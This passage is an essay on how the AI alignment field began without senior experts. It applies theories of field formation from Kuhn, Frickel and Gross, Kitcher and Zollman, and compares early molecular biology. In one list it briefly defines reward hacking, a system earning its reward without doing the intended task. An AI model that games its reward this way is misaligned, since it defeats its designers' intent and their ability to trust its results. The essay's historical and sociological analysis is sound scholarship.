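# Building a Research Field Without Senior Experts: The Case of AI Alignment

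## Why a field without experts is hard to start

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned system is trying to do what you want it to do. On that definition, an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its user wants them is still aligned.

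Researchers differ on what AI should be aligned with. *Position* (2024), a literature review, lists intentions, preferences, instructions and values as goals that different papers have adopted, and chooses values. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) combines intentions with values. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) leaves open whether the values should be a person's, an institution's or humanity's. The choice of goal matters because a system that follows every instruction will also follow harmful ones. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. That paper also presents evidence that people in the field often use a narrower concept.

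Before the mid-2010s hardly anyone did alignment research for a living. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), two organisations did almost all AI safety work in 2014, on $1.75 million between them. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, did little technical work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit outside academia, spent years mostly writing for the public and helping to run a conference, and turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. The count covers groups that set out to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) from superintelligent machines. It leaves out computer scientists who had relevant skills and worked on neighbouring topics such as software verification, but mostly did not think of themselves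 as working on alignment. David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

The main dates are these:

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the institute that later becomes MIRI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2016: MIRI announces a machine-learning agenda, researchers publish another in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the machine-learning conference ICML hosts a workshop on reliable systems.
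- 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) that can handle many different tasks.
- 2023: Leading AI researchers and company heads sign a statement that ranks extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- 2026: Over 100 experts contribute to a report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations nominate advisers to it.

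### What the first entrants lack

In a mature field, senior researchers teach newcomers skills and a sense of which problems matter, judge their work, vouch for them to employers and funders, and show by their own careers that a career is possible. The first people in a field have nobody to do any of this for them. "Trailblazer problem" is a convenient name for their position, but not a standard term in sociology.

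The idea of a paradigm, from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, helps describe what a field without experts lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains his view that scientists in normal periods work within a paradigm, which supplies the puzzles they solve. Kuhn also used the word for a solved problem that serves as a template for new ones. Students learn to use such templates by doing textbook exercises, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Members of a pre-paradigmatic field have not agreed on its problems, methods or standards of success, so they have no such exercises to give students.

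Alignment researchers have long applied the word to their own field, and some still do. In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth conceded in *The Field of AI Alignment* that a paradigm had partly formed, but complained that most researchers were working on the problems that were easy to study instead of the ones that needed solving. In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* was still proposing common standards of evidence. It starts from the values that Kuhn thought scientists share, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, and adds one for alignment, the safety margin that remains under worst-case uncertainty.

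Textbook exercises teach technique, but they are less useful for learning to choose what to work on. The cancer biologist Robert Weinberg said on the podcast Night Science that the hardest part of training young scientists is giving them a taste for problems that will still interest later generations. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), W. I. B. Beveridge wrote that taste also helps scientists drop weak hypotheses and judge discoveries before the evidence is decisive. He thought people could train it in themselves, for instance by reading about earlier discoveries, but this works best in a field that already has discoveries to read about. The first alignment researchers could borrow taste from mathematics or computer science, but they could not be sure it would carry over.

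A 2016 review gives a rough estimate of how much less researchers get done without supervision. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, reviewed five of MIRI's best recent results and compared the total with what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its technical advisers thought a supervised student would have got substantially more done in that time. The estimate comes from a summary of a conversation among advisers, and the sample leaned towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, so it is weak evidence about MIRI as a whole, but it does show that people who knew the subject thought supervision made a large difference.

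The same review is the best-documented case of the second difficulty, finding anyone to judge the work. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers read each of the four written papers. Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, also assessed them, although for one paper Open Philanthropy found only one outsider with the right background. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, then met with two colleagues and the technical advisers for a day to discuss their impressions. Open Philanthropy doubted that the agenda would do much to reduce the risks, and both the advisers and the outside reviewers had found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clear exception was a paper on computer-checked proof, which had appeared at a conference in an older field that already had standards for such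 work.

Open Philanthropy could not rule out that the work was good and the reviewers lacked the background to see its worth. It observed that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. But he may have collaborated with MIRI on earlier papers, so his view may not have been fully independent. MIRI had predicted that without much longer discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviewers could not tell good work from bad. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable but suggested that the importance of its results might be "inherently difficult to assess from the papers alone".

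Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years but still gave $500,000, partly because it thought its negative verdict might be mistaken. A year later it granted $3.75 million over three years, and recalled that it had found the technical quality of the research hard to evaluate. A funder in an established field can more or less rely on referees' verdicts, but Open Philanthropy had to assemble a panel and then discount what the panel told it.

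Vouching matters because reviewers and employers respond to names. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured the effect with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career colleague at the same institute. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Among those whose invitation named no author, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript listed only Inoua, 48% when it listed nobody and 23% when it listed only Smith. The penalty for being unknown was smaller when the invitation also named Inoua, because the people who then agreed to review were more lenient. The study covered one paper at one journal, but the gap between 65% and 23% is hard to attribute to chance.

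In established fields, newcomers can often write with an experienced co-author. *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing* (2018) reports that scientists seldom become senior authors in top multidisciplinary journals unless they have published there before. Newcomers with the fewest other credentials may gain most from such help. *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019) found that an early paper with a top scientist was associated with a markedly better career for juniors who were not in the top tenth for institution, productivity or citations, but made no difference for those in the top tenth on all three. *Taking census of physics* (2019) counts how many physicists enter a subfield with a co-author who has already published in it, but the first paper in a subfield cannot have such a co-author.

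In alignment, the pioneers' endorsement could even do harm. Open Philanthropy, a funder, had the impression that MIRI's way of communicating had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on the risks, for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas. Similarly, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the alignment community in Transformer to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

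At the end of 2016, a student would have found very few careers in the field. AI Impacts counted seven research fellows at MIRI, the largest group, and the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at Google DeepMind, most of whom had only just arrived. University work depended heavily on the Future of Life Institute, whose *2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes $7.1 million in awards to 37 teams under what it calls the first global research programme on keeping AI safe. The academic grants running at the time were due to end in 2018, and AI Impacts warned of a possible funding cliff. A newcomer could get a grant but could not know what funding would follow. Programmes to train people for the field came later.

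### What they gain

Newcomers to a field without experts also have few rivals. MIRI was writing about the value alignment problem (how to give a machine goals that match human values) in 2001, when, in Open Philanthropy's judgement, very few others gave it much attention. This early work eventually helped MIRI get funding, as Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it merited some support, whatever they thought of MIRI's recent papers.

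Early papers also tend to collect more citations. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out how many more they should collect if authors tend to cite papers that others have already cited. Put a field's papers in order of publication and let t run from 0 for the first to 1 for the latest. The expected number of citations is then

γ(t) = r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1)

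where r is a small constant that allows uncited papers to pick up their first citations, and α describes how unequally citations fall across the whole field. For research on the theory of networks, Newman's best fit was α = 2.28 and r = 6.38. With those values a paper 1% of the way through the sequence should receive about 227 citations, and one at the halfway point fewer than five. The content of the paper does not enter into the formula at all.

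The real figures followed the same pattern but were less extreme. Among 2,407 papers on networks, the earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08. Early papers in a branch of particle physics showed a similar advantage over 24 years. Those in research on adult neural stem cells showed none, which Newman attributed to the topic being part of a larger, older field. The prediction for alignment therefore depends on whether later authors treat it as its own field or as a branch of machine learning. Treating these numbers as advice is also a problem, because Newman built the network sample from five early papers that had become well cited and the papers that cited them. Such a sample leaves out topics that attracted a few enthusiasts and then died, and anyone who enters a field at the very start risks picking one of those.

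The first entrants also get to choose the words and the questions. Burden and colleagues trace several of the field's standard terms to this early period. Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. "Corrigibility", for a system's openness to correction by its overseers, comes from a 2015 paper by MIRI's Nate Soares and colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did something similar for machine learning. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts, it organised the subject around five problems:

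- negative side effects
- reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task
- scalable oversight, or supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check
- safe exploration
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Influence of this kind can outlast the reasons for it. Much early writing assumed that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Later researchers had to check whether the argument for existential risk depended on that assumption, and Burden and colleagues conclude that it did not.

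Freedom is the hardest of the gains to value. With no supervisor or hiring committee to please, MIRI could spend years on a highly theoretical programme that placed little emphasis on deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed in 2016 that this work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Given how far deep learning has come since, this looks like a serious drawback of that freedom. But the advisers could not have been sure of that in 2016, and a field that permitted only fashionable approaches would have had no alignment research at all in 2001. Alexey Guzey's essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* describes this predicament. People who arrive too early are doing alchemy until some fact about the world changes and the same activity becomes chemistry, and it is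 obvious only afterwards which fact it was.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on this trade-off is indirect, because nobody can rerun the start of a field with and without mentors. Theories of how fields form suggest what to look for but don't measure how much each factor matters. Histories of other fields record what happened, but a handful of cases cannot separate the causes of growth when fields differ so much. Coefficient Giving's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* found huge differences in who funded fields and in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

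Statistical studies can follow thousands of scientists and compare similar ones, but nearly all of those scientists worked in fields that already had journals and professors. The early alignment researchers' own accounts are more directly relevant, though people who gave up are less likely to have written one, and people tend to remember events as neater than they were. Dated public statements are a partial check on memory, but they record only what someone was willing to say in public. Surveys can include the majority of AI researchers, who have not spoken publicly on the subject, but they cover only those who reply.

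Even counting the field's researchers is hard. One estimate put the number of technical AI safety researchers in 2016 at under 50, and its author later revised it to over 100. Outside observers have less stake in the answer than insiders do, but like Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, they may not know the work well enough to judge it.

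## Theories of how research fields form

Theorists disagree about what turns a few people with a shared interest into a research field. Thomas Kuhn thought it was a solved problem that others could use as a model. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross put more weight on organised support. Philosophers who build mathematical models of science have studied how credit and communication affect what researchers work on. All of these theorists wrote about science in general or about older fields, so applying their ideas to alignment takes some interpretation.

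### Model solutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used the study of light before Newton as an example of science without a shared paradigm. One school took light to be particles that bodies give off, another took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and there were several others. Because writers could not assume that their readers shared their basic beliefs, each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and spent much of his book arguing with the other schools. Kuhn insisted that these writers were scientists and that Newton drew on their work, but he thought the net result was "something less than science".

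His account of electricity describes how a field gets out of this state. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. With no theory for judging which facts mattered, they collected whatever was at hand and left out details that later turned out to be important. Hardly any early account mentions that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical, not electrical. One school thought electricity was a fluid, so several of its members tried to bottle it. Their attempts led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most persuasive argument for his theory, although the theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. With a shared theory, electricians could agree on which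 experiments were worth doing, and they stopped going over the fundamentals.

Kuhn held that students prepare to join a scientific community mainly by studying solved problems like Franklin's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model solution suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for judging the answers. A teacher without one therefore has no exercises to assign, no accepted method to demonstrate and no standard for marking the result. Such a teacher can teach mostly a point of view, plus any techniques brought from another field.

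Kuhn softened this in a postscript to the second edition, where he said that early schools do have paradigms, but of a different kind. A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and "guarantees that the truly clever practitioner will succeed". On this view, a school in a young field can train pupils in its own way of working but can't assure them that the able ones will succeed. The revision fits alignment in 2016 better than the original does. MIRI could teach a newcomer its kind of mathematics, but the newcomer had no way to know whether outsiders would ever count the results as progress. The field was also large enough for the theory to apply, since Kuhn thought that scientific communities typically had about a hundred members and sometimes far fewer. He cited early work on the question by Nicholas Mullins, a sociologist who later divided the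 growth of a specialty into stages.

Two of Kuhn's exceptions matter for alignment. The first is fields such as biochemistry, which arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. Such a field can inherit model solutions from the older specialties, and a machine-learning researcher who takes up alignment brings methods, benchmarks and a sense of what a finished paper looks like. The lack of anything to teach is more serious for questions that researchers in older fields had hardly studied, such as how to build a system that accepts correction from its overseers. The second exception is medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside need. Sciences usually gained journals, societies and a place in the curriculum with their first paradigm, but Kuhn did not think this held for practical fields. Alignment also exists to meet a practical need, so it could acquire conferences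 and courses well before its researchers agree on how to do the work.

### Organised support

Kuhn thought that one school almost always wins for reasons internal to science, chiefly its power to solve puzzles. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, looked instead at what the winners do to gain support. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". The definition requires resistance because people whose ideas meet no opposition don't need a movement. Such movements are also political, because success would change who gets posts, money and attention. Early alignment research fits the definition, since it had a programme and an organisation, and most academics dismissed it.

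Frickel and Gross offer four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the main tendencies of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, funding and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where its members can spend time with potential recruits.
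4. Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Alignment fits the first proposition poorly. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, summarises the reasoning behind it: breaking with the mainstream is risky, and older scholars with high standing have the freedom and resources to take the risk. MIRI and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no such standing, and computer scientists had little reason to care what they thought of the field. Nick Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but as a philosopher.

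The movement would fit the proposition if it were dated from 2014 or later, when better-known people had begun to take an interest, but a date chosen because it fits the theory can't count as evidence for it. If status matters because it protects people who have careers to lose, then people with no academic career to lose can manage without it, as long as somebody pays them. MIRI had donors and did not need a computer science department to approve of its work. Its lack of status caused trouble later, when it needed outsiders to judge the work and vouch for it. This case suggests a second way for a movement to start, though a single exception doesn't refute a claim about what is "more likely".

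The facts about resources fit the theory, though they don't prove much. The field stayed tiny while money was scarce, and the Future of Life Institute's awards then brought in people from universities. But Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because MIRI had already been working on the problem for years, so the grants are as much a result of the movement as a cause of it. *R5* also lists secure academic posts among what a movement's members eventually need. Alignment may test this claim, because by the end of 2016 most of its full-time researchers worked at one nonprofit and one company.

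Frickel and Gross are interested in meeting places such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. Departments with graduate programmes are especially useful because new students arrive every year and stay for several years. Early alignment researchers had almost no access to these departments. MIRI's public writing and conference work reached people who were already curious about the subject, but rarely people whom a professor might have steered towards it. Recruiting this way also risked insularity. The 2016 ICML workshop differed in that the people there already had technical training.

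The fourth proposition fits the case best. Open Philanthropy suspected that MIRI's way of communicating had put off mainstream researchers, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described related worries in terms that machine-learning researchers used every day. But another explanation is possible, because *Concrete Problems* also gave readers problems they could run experiments on, and Kuhn would have expected such problems to attract people however they were worded. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need a paper that presented the same problems in different wording.

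MIRI took an interest in this theory before most of the field's growth. Muehlhauser (2014), then head of MIRI, interviewed Frickel for the institute in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Frickel suggested that the theory might help academics who want to change their field's direction, and he warned them against the "largely mistaken belief that science is driven by the best new ideas". New ideas are necessary, he said, but the ones that win have champions who build networks and alliances. Neither man mentioned AI, and the interview is not evidence that MIRI changed its plans as a result.

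Frickel's main example was the dispute over climate change in the United States. He argues that climate change deniers organised first and blocked policy for years, even though scientists had the better data. This supports his warning, but it also means that a movement's success is weak evidence that its ideas are right. If alignment grew because its supporters organised well, its growth is no reason to think they were right about the danger.

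Frickel called the theory a product "still under development" and told Muehlhauser that case studies by themselves don't yield general knowledge. He wanted studies that compared disciplines, countries and periods. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* raises a related objection, that the propositions are a list of helpful conditions and not a general theory. The proposition that money helps a movement, for example, would surprise few people. The article drew on failed movements as well as successful ones, which makes the list more credible, but it doesn't estimate how much each condition matters, so a funder could not use it to choose between paying for a workshop and paying for a professorship.

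### Credit and the choice of problem

Someone who agrees that a new problem matters still has to decide whether to work on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should divide its members among rival methods, and whether selfish people would divide themselves that way. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, which everyone agrees is more likely to work, or guess and build models. If every chemist uses X-rays, nobody builds models, and the community fails whenever X-rays don't work.

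Suppose there are N chemists and n of them use X-rays. In one version of the model, the chance that X-rays succeed is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)), and the chance that model-building succeeds is p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n))). Here p₁ and p₂ are the highest chances that each method could reach with unlimited staff, and k describes how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's overall chance is the sum. When it pays to divide the chemists, the sum is largest at

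n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. As X-rays become crowded, each user's chance shrinks, and some chemists do better by switching. If k is large enough, they settle near

n = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

With illustrative values of N = 100, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3 (not Kitcher's own), the best split puts about 53 chemists on X-rays and gives an 89% chance of success. If each chemist seeks the prize, 68 work on X-rays and the chance of success is almost the same. If all 100 ignore the prize and choose the better method, the chance is 60%.

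The result is less encouraging for a method that needs a critical mass. Kitcher represented this case with an S-shaped curve, on which the first few people achieve very little. With the same ceilings, and with 20 people needed to get the most out of either method, a chemist who stays with the crowd has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One who leaves alone to build models has about a 0.2% chance. If four leave together, each has almost a 0.8% chance, and others then have a reason to follow. The community can therefore stay with the old method even though many of its members would gain from moving together. Kitcher pointed out that a laboratory director can solve the problem by taking the graduate students along.

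Early alignment had hardly any such directors. Under this model, a large round of grants should do more than the same money given to one researcher at a time, because each recipient knows that others are moving too. The Future of Life Institute made its awards in such a round, though not necessarily for that reason. Kitcher also noted that the difficulty of retraining may keep people from moving between fields, which would make a joint move even harder.

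Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, as is usual in science. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that the argument depends on strong assumptions about whether findings will replicate. If many first results are wrong, a second team adds something by checking them, but the rule gives that team little or no credit.

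A more basic weakness of these models, as Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, is that each scientist knows what all the others are working on and how likely every project is to succeed. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal rewards, an easier one and a harder one that needed more people. Each scientist had a position on a surface 35 units across and could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance. When that distance fell to 12 units, most of the scientists chose the easier project, although the community would have done better with more on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody chose the harder project. John Wentworth's complaint that alignment researchers flock to problems that are easy to study describes something similar, although not knowing what colleagues are doing is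 only one possible cause.

Alignment also lacked the prize. Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016 could not be sure they would. Credit can't attract people to a problem if nobody can tell when someone has solved it. The early citations that Newman found in some new fields are a form of credit that doesn't require a correct answer, but they arrive only if the field survives. The models also start from a fixed list of projects. Someone had to put alignment on the list before anyone could weigh the reward for working on it, and neither Kitcher nor Strevens set out to explain that step.

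### When a group agrees too early

In the simulations by Muldoon and Weisberg, scientists do better when they know what their colleagues are working on. Knowing their colleagues' results can make them do worse. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers deciding whether to test a new treatment. The old treatment is well understood, so further work on it reveals nothing about the new one. The researchers initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour the new treatment run trials of it.

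Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. When all four researchers share the results and update by Bayes's rule, their probabilities that it is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so they stop testing it and never learn that it is better. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 0.56 and run another trial.

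Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In one arrangement the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, and in another everyone saw all the results. The ring reached the right answer more often but took longer. Among all possible six-person networks, four of the five most reliable had the minimum number of links needed to keep everyone connected. In such a network, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few people, while the others keep collecting data that may correct the mistake.

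Zollman's result is weak grounds for keeping researchers in a young field apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran his model with a wider range of numbers in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that the benefit of isolation mostly disappeared. Zollman had compared an old option that works 50% of the time with a new one that works 50.1% of the time. In a group of ten, with 1,000 trials per person in each round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was under two percentage points when the new option worked 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. Larger groups gained little from isolation and took much longer. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20.

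Isolation therefore helps only when learning is hard, that is, when the group is small, the data are few and the options are close in quality. Alignment in 2016 had very little experimental evidence, but with perhaps a hundred technical researchers, the field was as large as the biggest groups in these simulations, which gained little from isolation. A single small team such as MIRI's is closer in size to the groups that did benefit. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a shortage of good data is a strange reason to withhold data, and they suggest better remedies that still let everyone see all the results. Researchers can demand more evidence before they drop an idea, or some of them can keep exploring an option that looks worse.

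Stubbornness has sometimes been useful in science. Kitcher mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out. He also mentions Joseph Priestley, who held on to the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, after almost every other chemist had dropped it. Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thought chemistry was better off because someone had given the theory every chance to succeed. This is probably the best theoretical case for MIRI's early persistence. If the few people studying a question all give up, nobody is left to discover that they gave up too soon. The argument applies just as well to questions that lead nowhere, so it can justify keeping a few people on an unpopular problem but not moving a whole field to it.

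Rosenstock and colleagues describe models like Zollman's as "how-potentially" stories, which draw attention to something that might happen in a real community. Because they don't know which real communities resemble which models, they became less confident that the effect is common. Zollman's model is an especially loose match for alignment, because its researchers learn after every round how often a method worked, whereas early alignment researchers were writing about systems that did not yet exist. The model shows that sharing everything can backfire, but nobody can use it to work out whether alignment researchers talked to each other too much.

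### A model of mentor growth

None of these models includes teaching. The simple model below does. It is the author's own illustration and not a published result. Let M(t) be the number of mentors in a field at time t, in years. Then

dM/dt = k·f·M(t − τ) + s

Here k is the number of people each mentor trains in a year (unrelated to Kitcher's k), f is the share of them who become mentors, and τ is the number of years this takes. The last term, s, is the number of new mentors each year whom nobody in the field trained, because they either taught themselves or were already senior in another field.

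If M and s are both zero, M stays zero. This is the trailblazer problem in its barest form: however good a training scheme is, it produces nobody without a first mentor to run it. Once there are some mentors, the field can grow without any inflow. With s = 0, growth settles at a continuous rate g that satisfies

g = k·f·e^(−gτ)

and the yearly increase is e^g − 1. Some examples:

| Trained per mentor a year (k) | Share who become mentors (f) | Delay in years (τ) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
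|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 24% | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 15% | 4.9 years |

Halving the delay helps about as much as doubling the share of trainees who become mentors. A shorter course could therefore help a lot, but only if its graduates can choose problems and supervise others. If halving the delay also halves the share who become mentors, growth falls from 24% to about 19%.

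The inflow matters most at the beginning. Suppose a field starts with no mentors and gains two a year from outside, with k = 2, f = 1/4 and τ = 4. After four years it has eight mentors, none of whom had a mentor in the field. After eight years it has 24, of whom 16 came from outside. For the first six years, more new mentors come from outside than from the field's own training, so growth depends mostly on attracting established academics and giving self-taught researchers time to develop. After that, training adds more mentors each year than the inflow does, and mentors trained in the field become the majority after about ten years.

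The model doesn't account for mentors leaving. If they leave at a rate of 10% a year, the 24% in the first row of the table drops to about 18%. The model also omits the jobs and supervisors' salaries that growth needs to continue for long. The equation treats all mentors as equal and assumes that they have something worth teaching, an assumption that Kuhn's account puts in doubt for a young field. If the first mentors are wrong about which problems matter, a higher growth rate spreads the mistake faster.

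A good fit between the equation and a field's history also cannot show that mentoring caused the growth. If s and f can be chosen freely, the equation can reproduce almost any rising curve, including that of a field whose newcomers nearly all taught themselves. Distinguishing growth through mentoring from growth through self-teaching would require records of who trained whom, how long the training took, and how many trainees went on to supervise others.

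## How five other fields began

A field with no mentors of its own has to get its first ones from elsewhere, and the histories of other fields show where theirs came from. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, collected several such histories for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and 2017. In the version Coefficient Giving published, he explains that he picked cases mostly because they had usable sources and resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016. The youngest fields the funder was dealing with were in AI, so the lessons were most likely to be useful there soon.

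Muehlhauser wrote about bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, and law and economics, along with several political movements. He did not write about molecular biology, but other authors have described its beginnings in detail, including what became of the students on its first training course.

### Molecular biology

Max Delbrück, who led the best-known group of early molecular biologists, took his doctorate in theoretical physics in 1930. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993) traces his change of field to a stay in Copenhagen the next year with the physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr wondered whether locating an organism's molecules might rule out observing how the organism behaves, much as physicists cannot describe light as a wave and as particles at the same time. Delbrück was intrigued enough to learn some biology. He took a physics job in Berlin because it was near a biology institute,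 and met regularly with a geneticist and other scientists for discussions that could last ten hours. Their 1935 paper on the nature of the gene appeared in a little-known journal and, by Delbrück's account, got little notice.

In 1937 Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship to study fruit flies with Thomas Hunt Morgan's genetics group. He had excellent teachers there, but he found the group's jargon too hard to master in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar by Emory Ellis on bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria, he went to ask Ellis about it. Ellis's methods were simple, and anyone could count the virus particles because each left a clear spot on a layer of bacteria. Delbrück asked to join him. After a year Ellis went back to cancer research. Of the two leading phage researchers before them, one had died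 and the other had changed fields, and neither had left students to continue the work. Delbrück had someone to teach him the techniques for a year, but nobody to tell him which problems to work on. The lack of experts also made the subject easier to enter than fruit-fly genetics, and he was soon contributing mathematics that earlier phage researchers had not used.

The Rockefeller Foundation continued to support him when he became a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University in 1940, paying half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. This was part of a much larger programme that ran from 1933 to 1951 under Warren Weaver, a mathematician who headed the foundation's natural sciences division. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. He coined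 the term "molecular biology" in 1938. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* adds that scientists who moved into the field in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble. It also reports that 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people the foundation had supported, on average more than 19 years before the prize. This count leaves out the grantees who achieved little, so it cannot show how good Weaver was at choosing people.

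Delbrück's most important early collaborator was Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working in New York. In 1943 they published an experiment that gave phage researchers something close to one of Kuhn's model solutions. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria survive and their descendants are resistant. The survivors either became resistant through contact with the phage or were already resistant because of a chance mutation. These explanations were hard to tell apart because nobody could detect resistance without adding phage.

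Luria solved this by growing many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, adding phage to all of them and comparing the numbers of survivors. If contact with the phage causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the counts should differ only as much as random sampling would explain. If earlier mutation causes it, the counts should vary far more, because a bacterium that mutates ten divisions before the phage is added leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates just before then leaves only itself. Delbrück worked out the mathematics within two weeks of hearing the idea. The counts varied much more than sampling could explain, so the bacteria had mutated before contact with the phage. A physicist could follow the argument without knowing much biology, and other researchers could apply the same reasoning to new questions.

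Two practical decisions helped others join in. Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", under which they concentrated on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins explained in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), quoted in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), that Delbrück had realised he would not get enough students soon enough in the usual way to keep up the momentum of his and Luria's discoveries. At Vanderbilt he had no biology students and had recruited only one colleague.

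The course admitted biologists, biochemists and physicists, from recent PhDs to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard. The first class had to pass a test in arithmetic with large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. Hayes reports that of about 130 people who attended in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is about 23%, close to the quarter assumed in the first row of the mentor-growth table. But a recognised researcher is not necessarily a mentor, and some of the 30 would probably have entered the field without the course.

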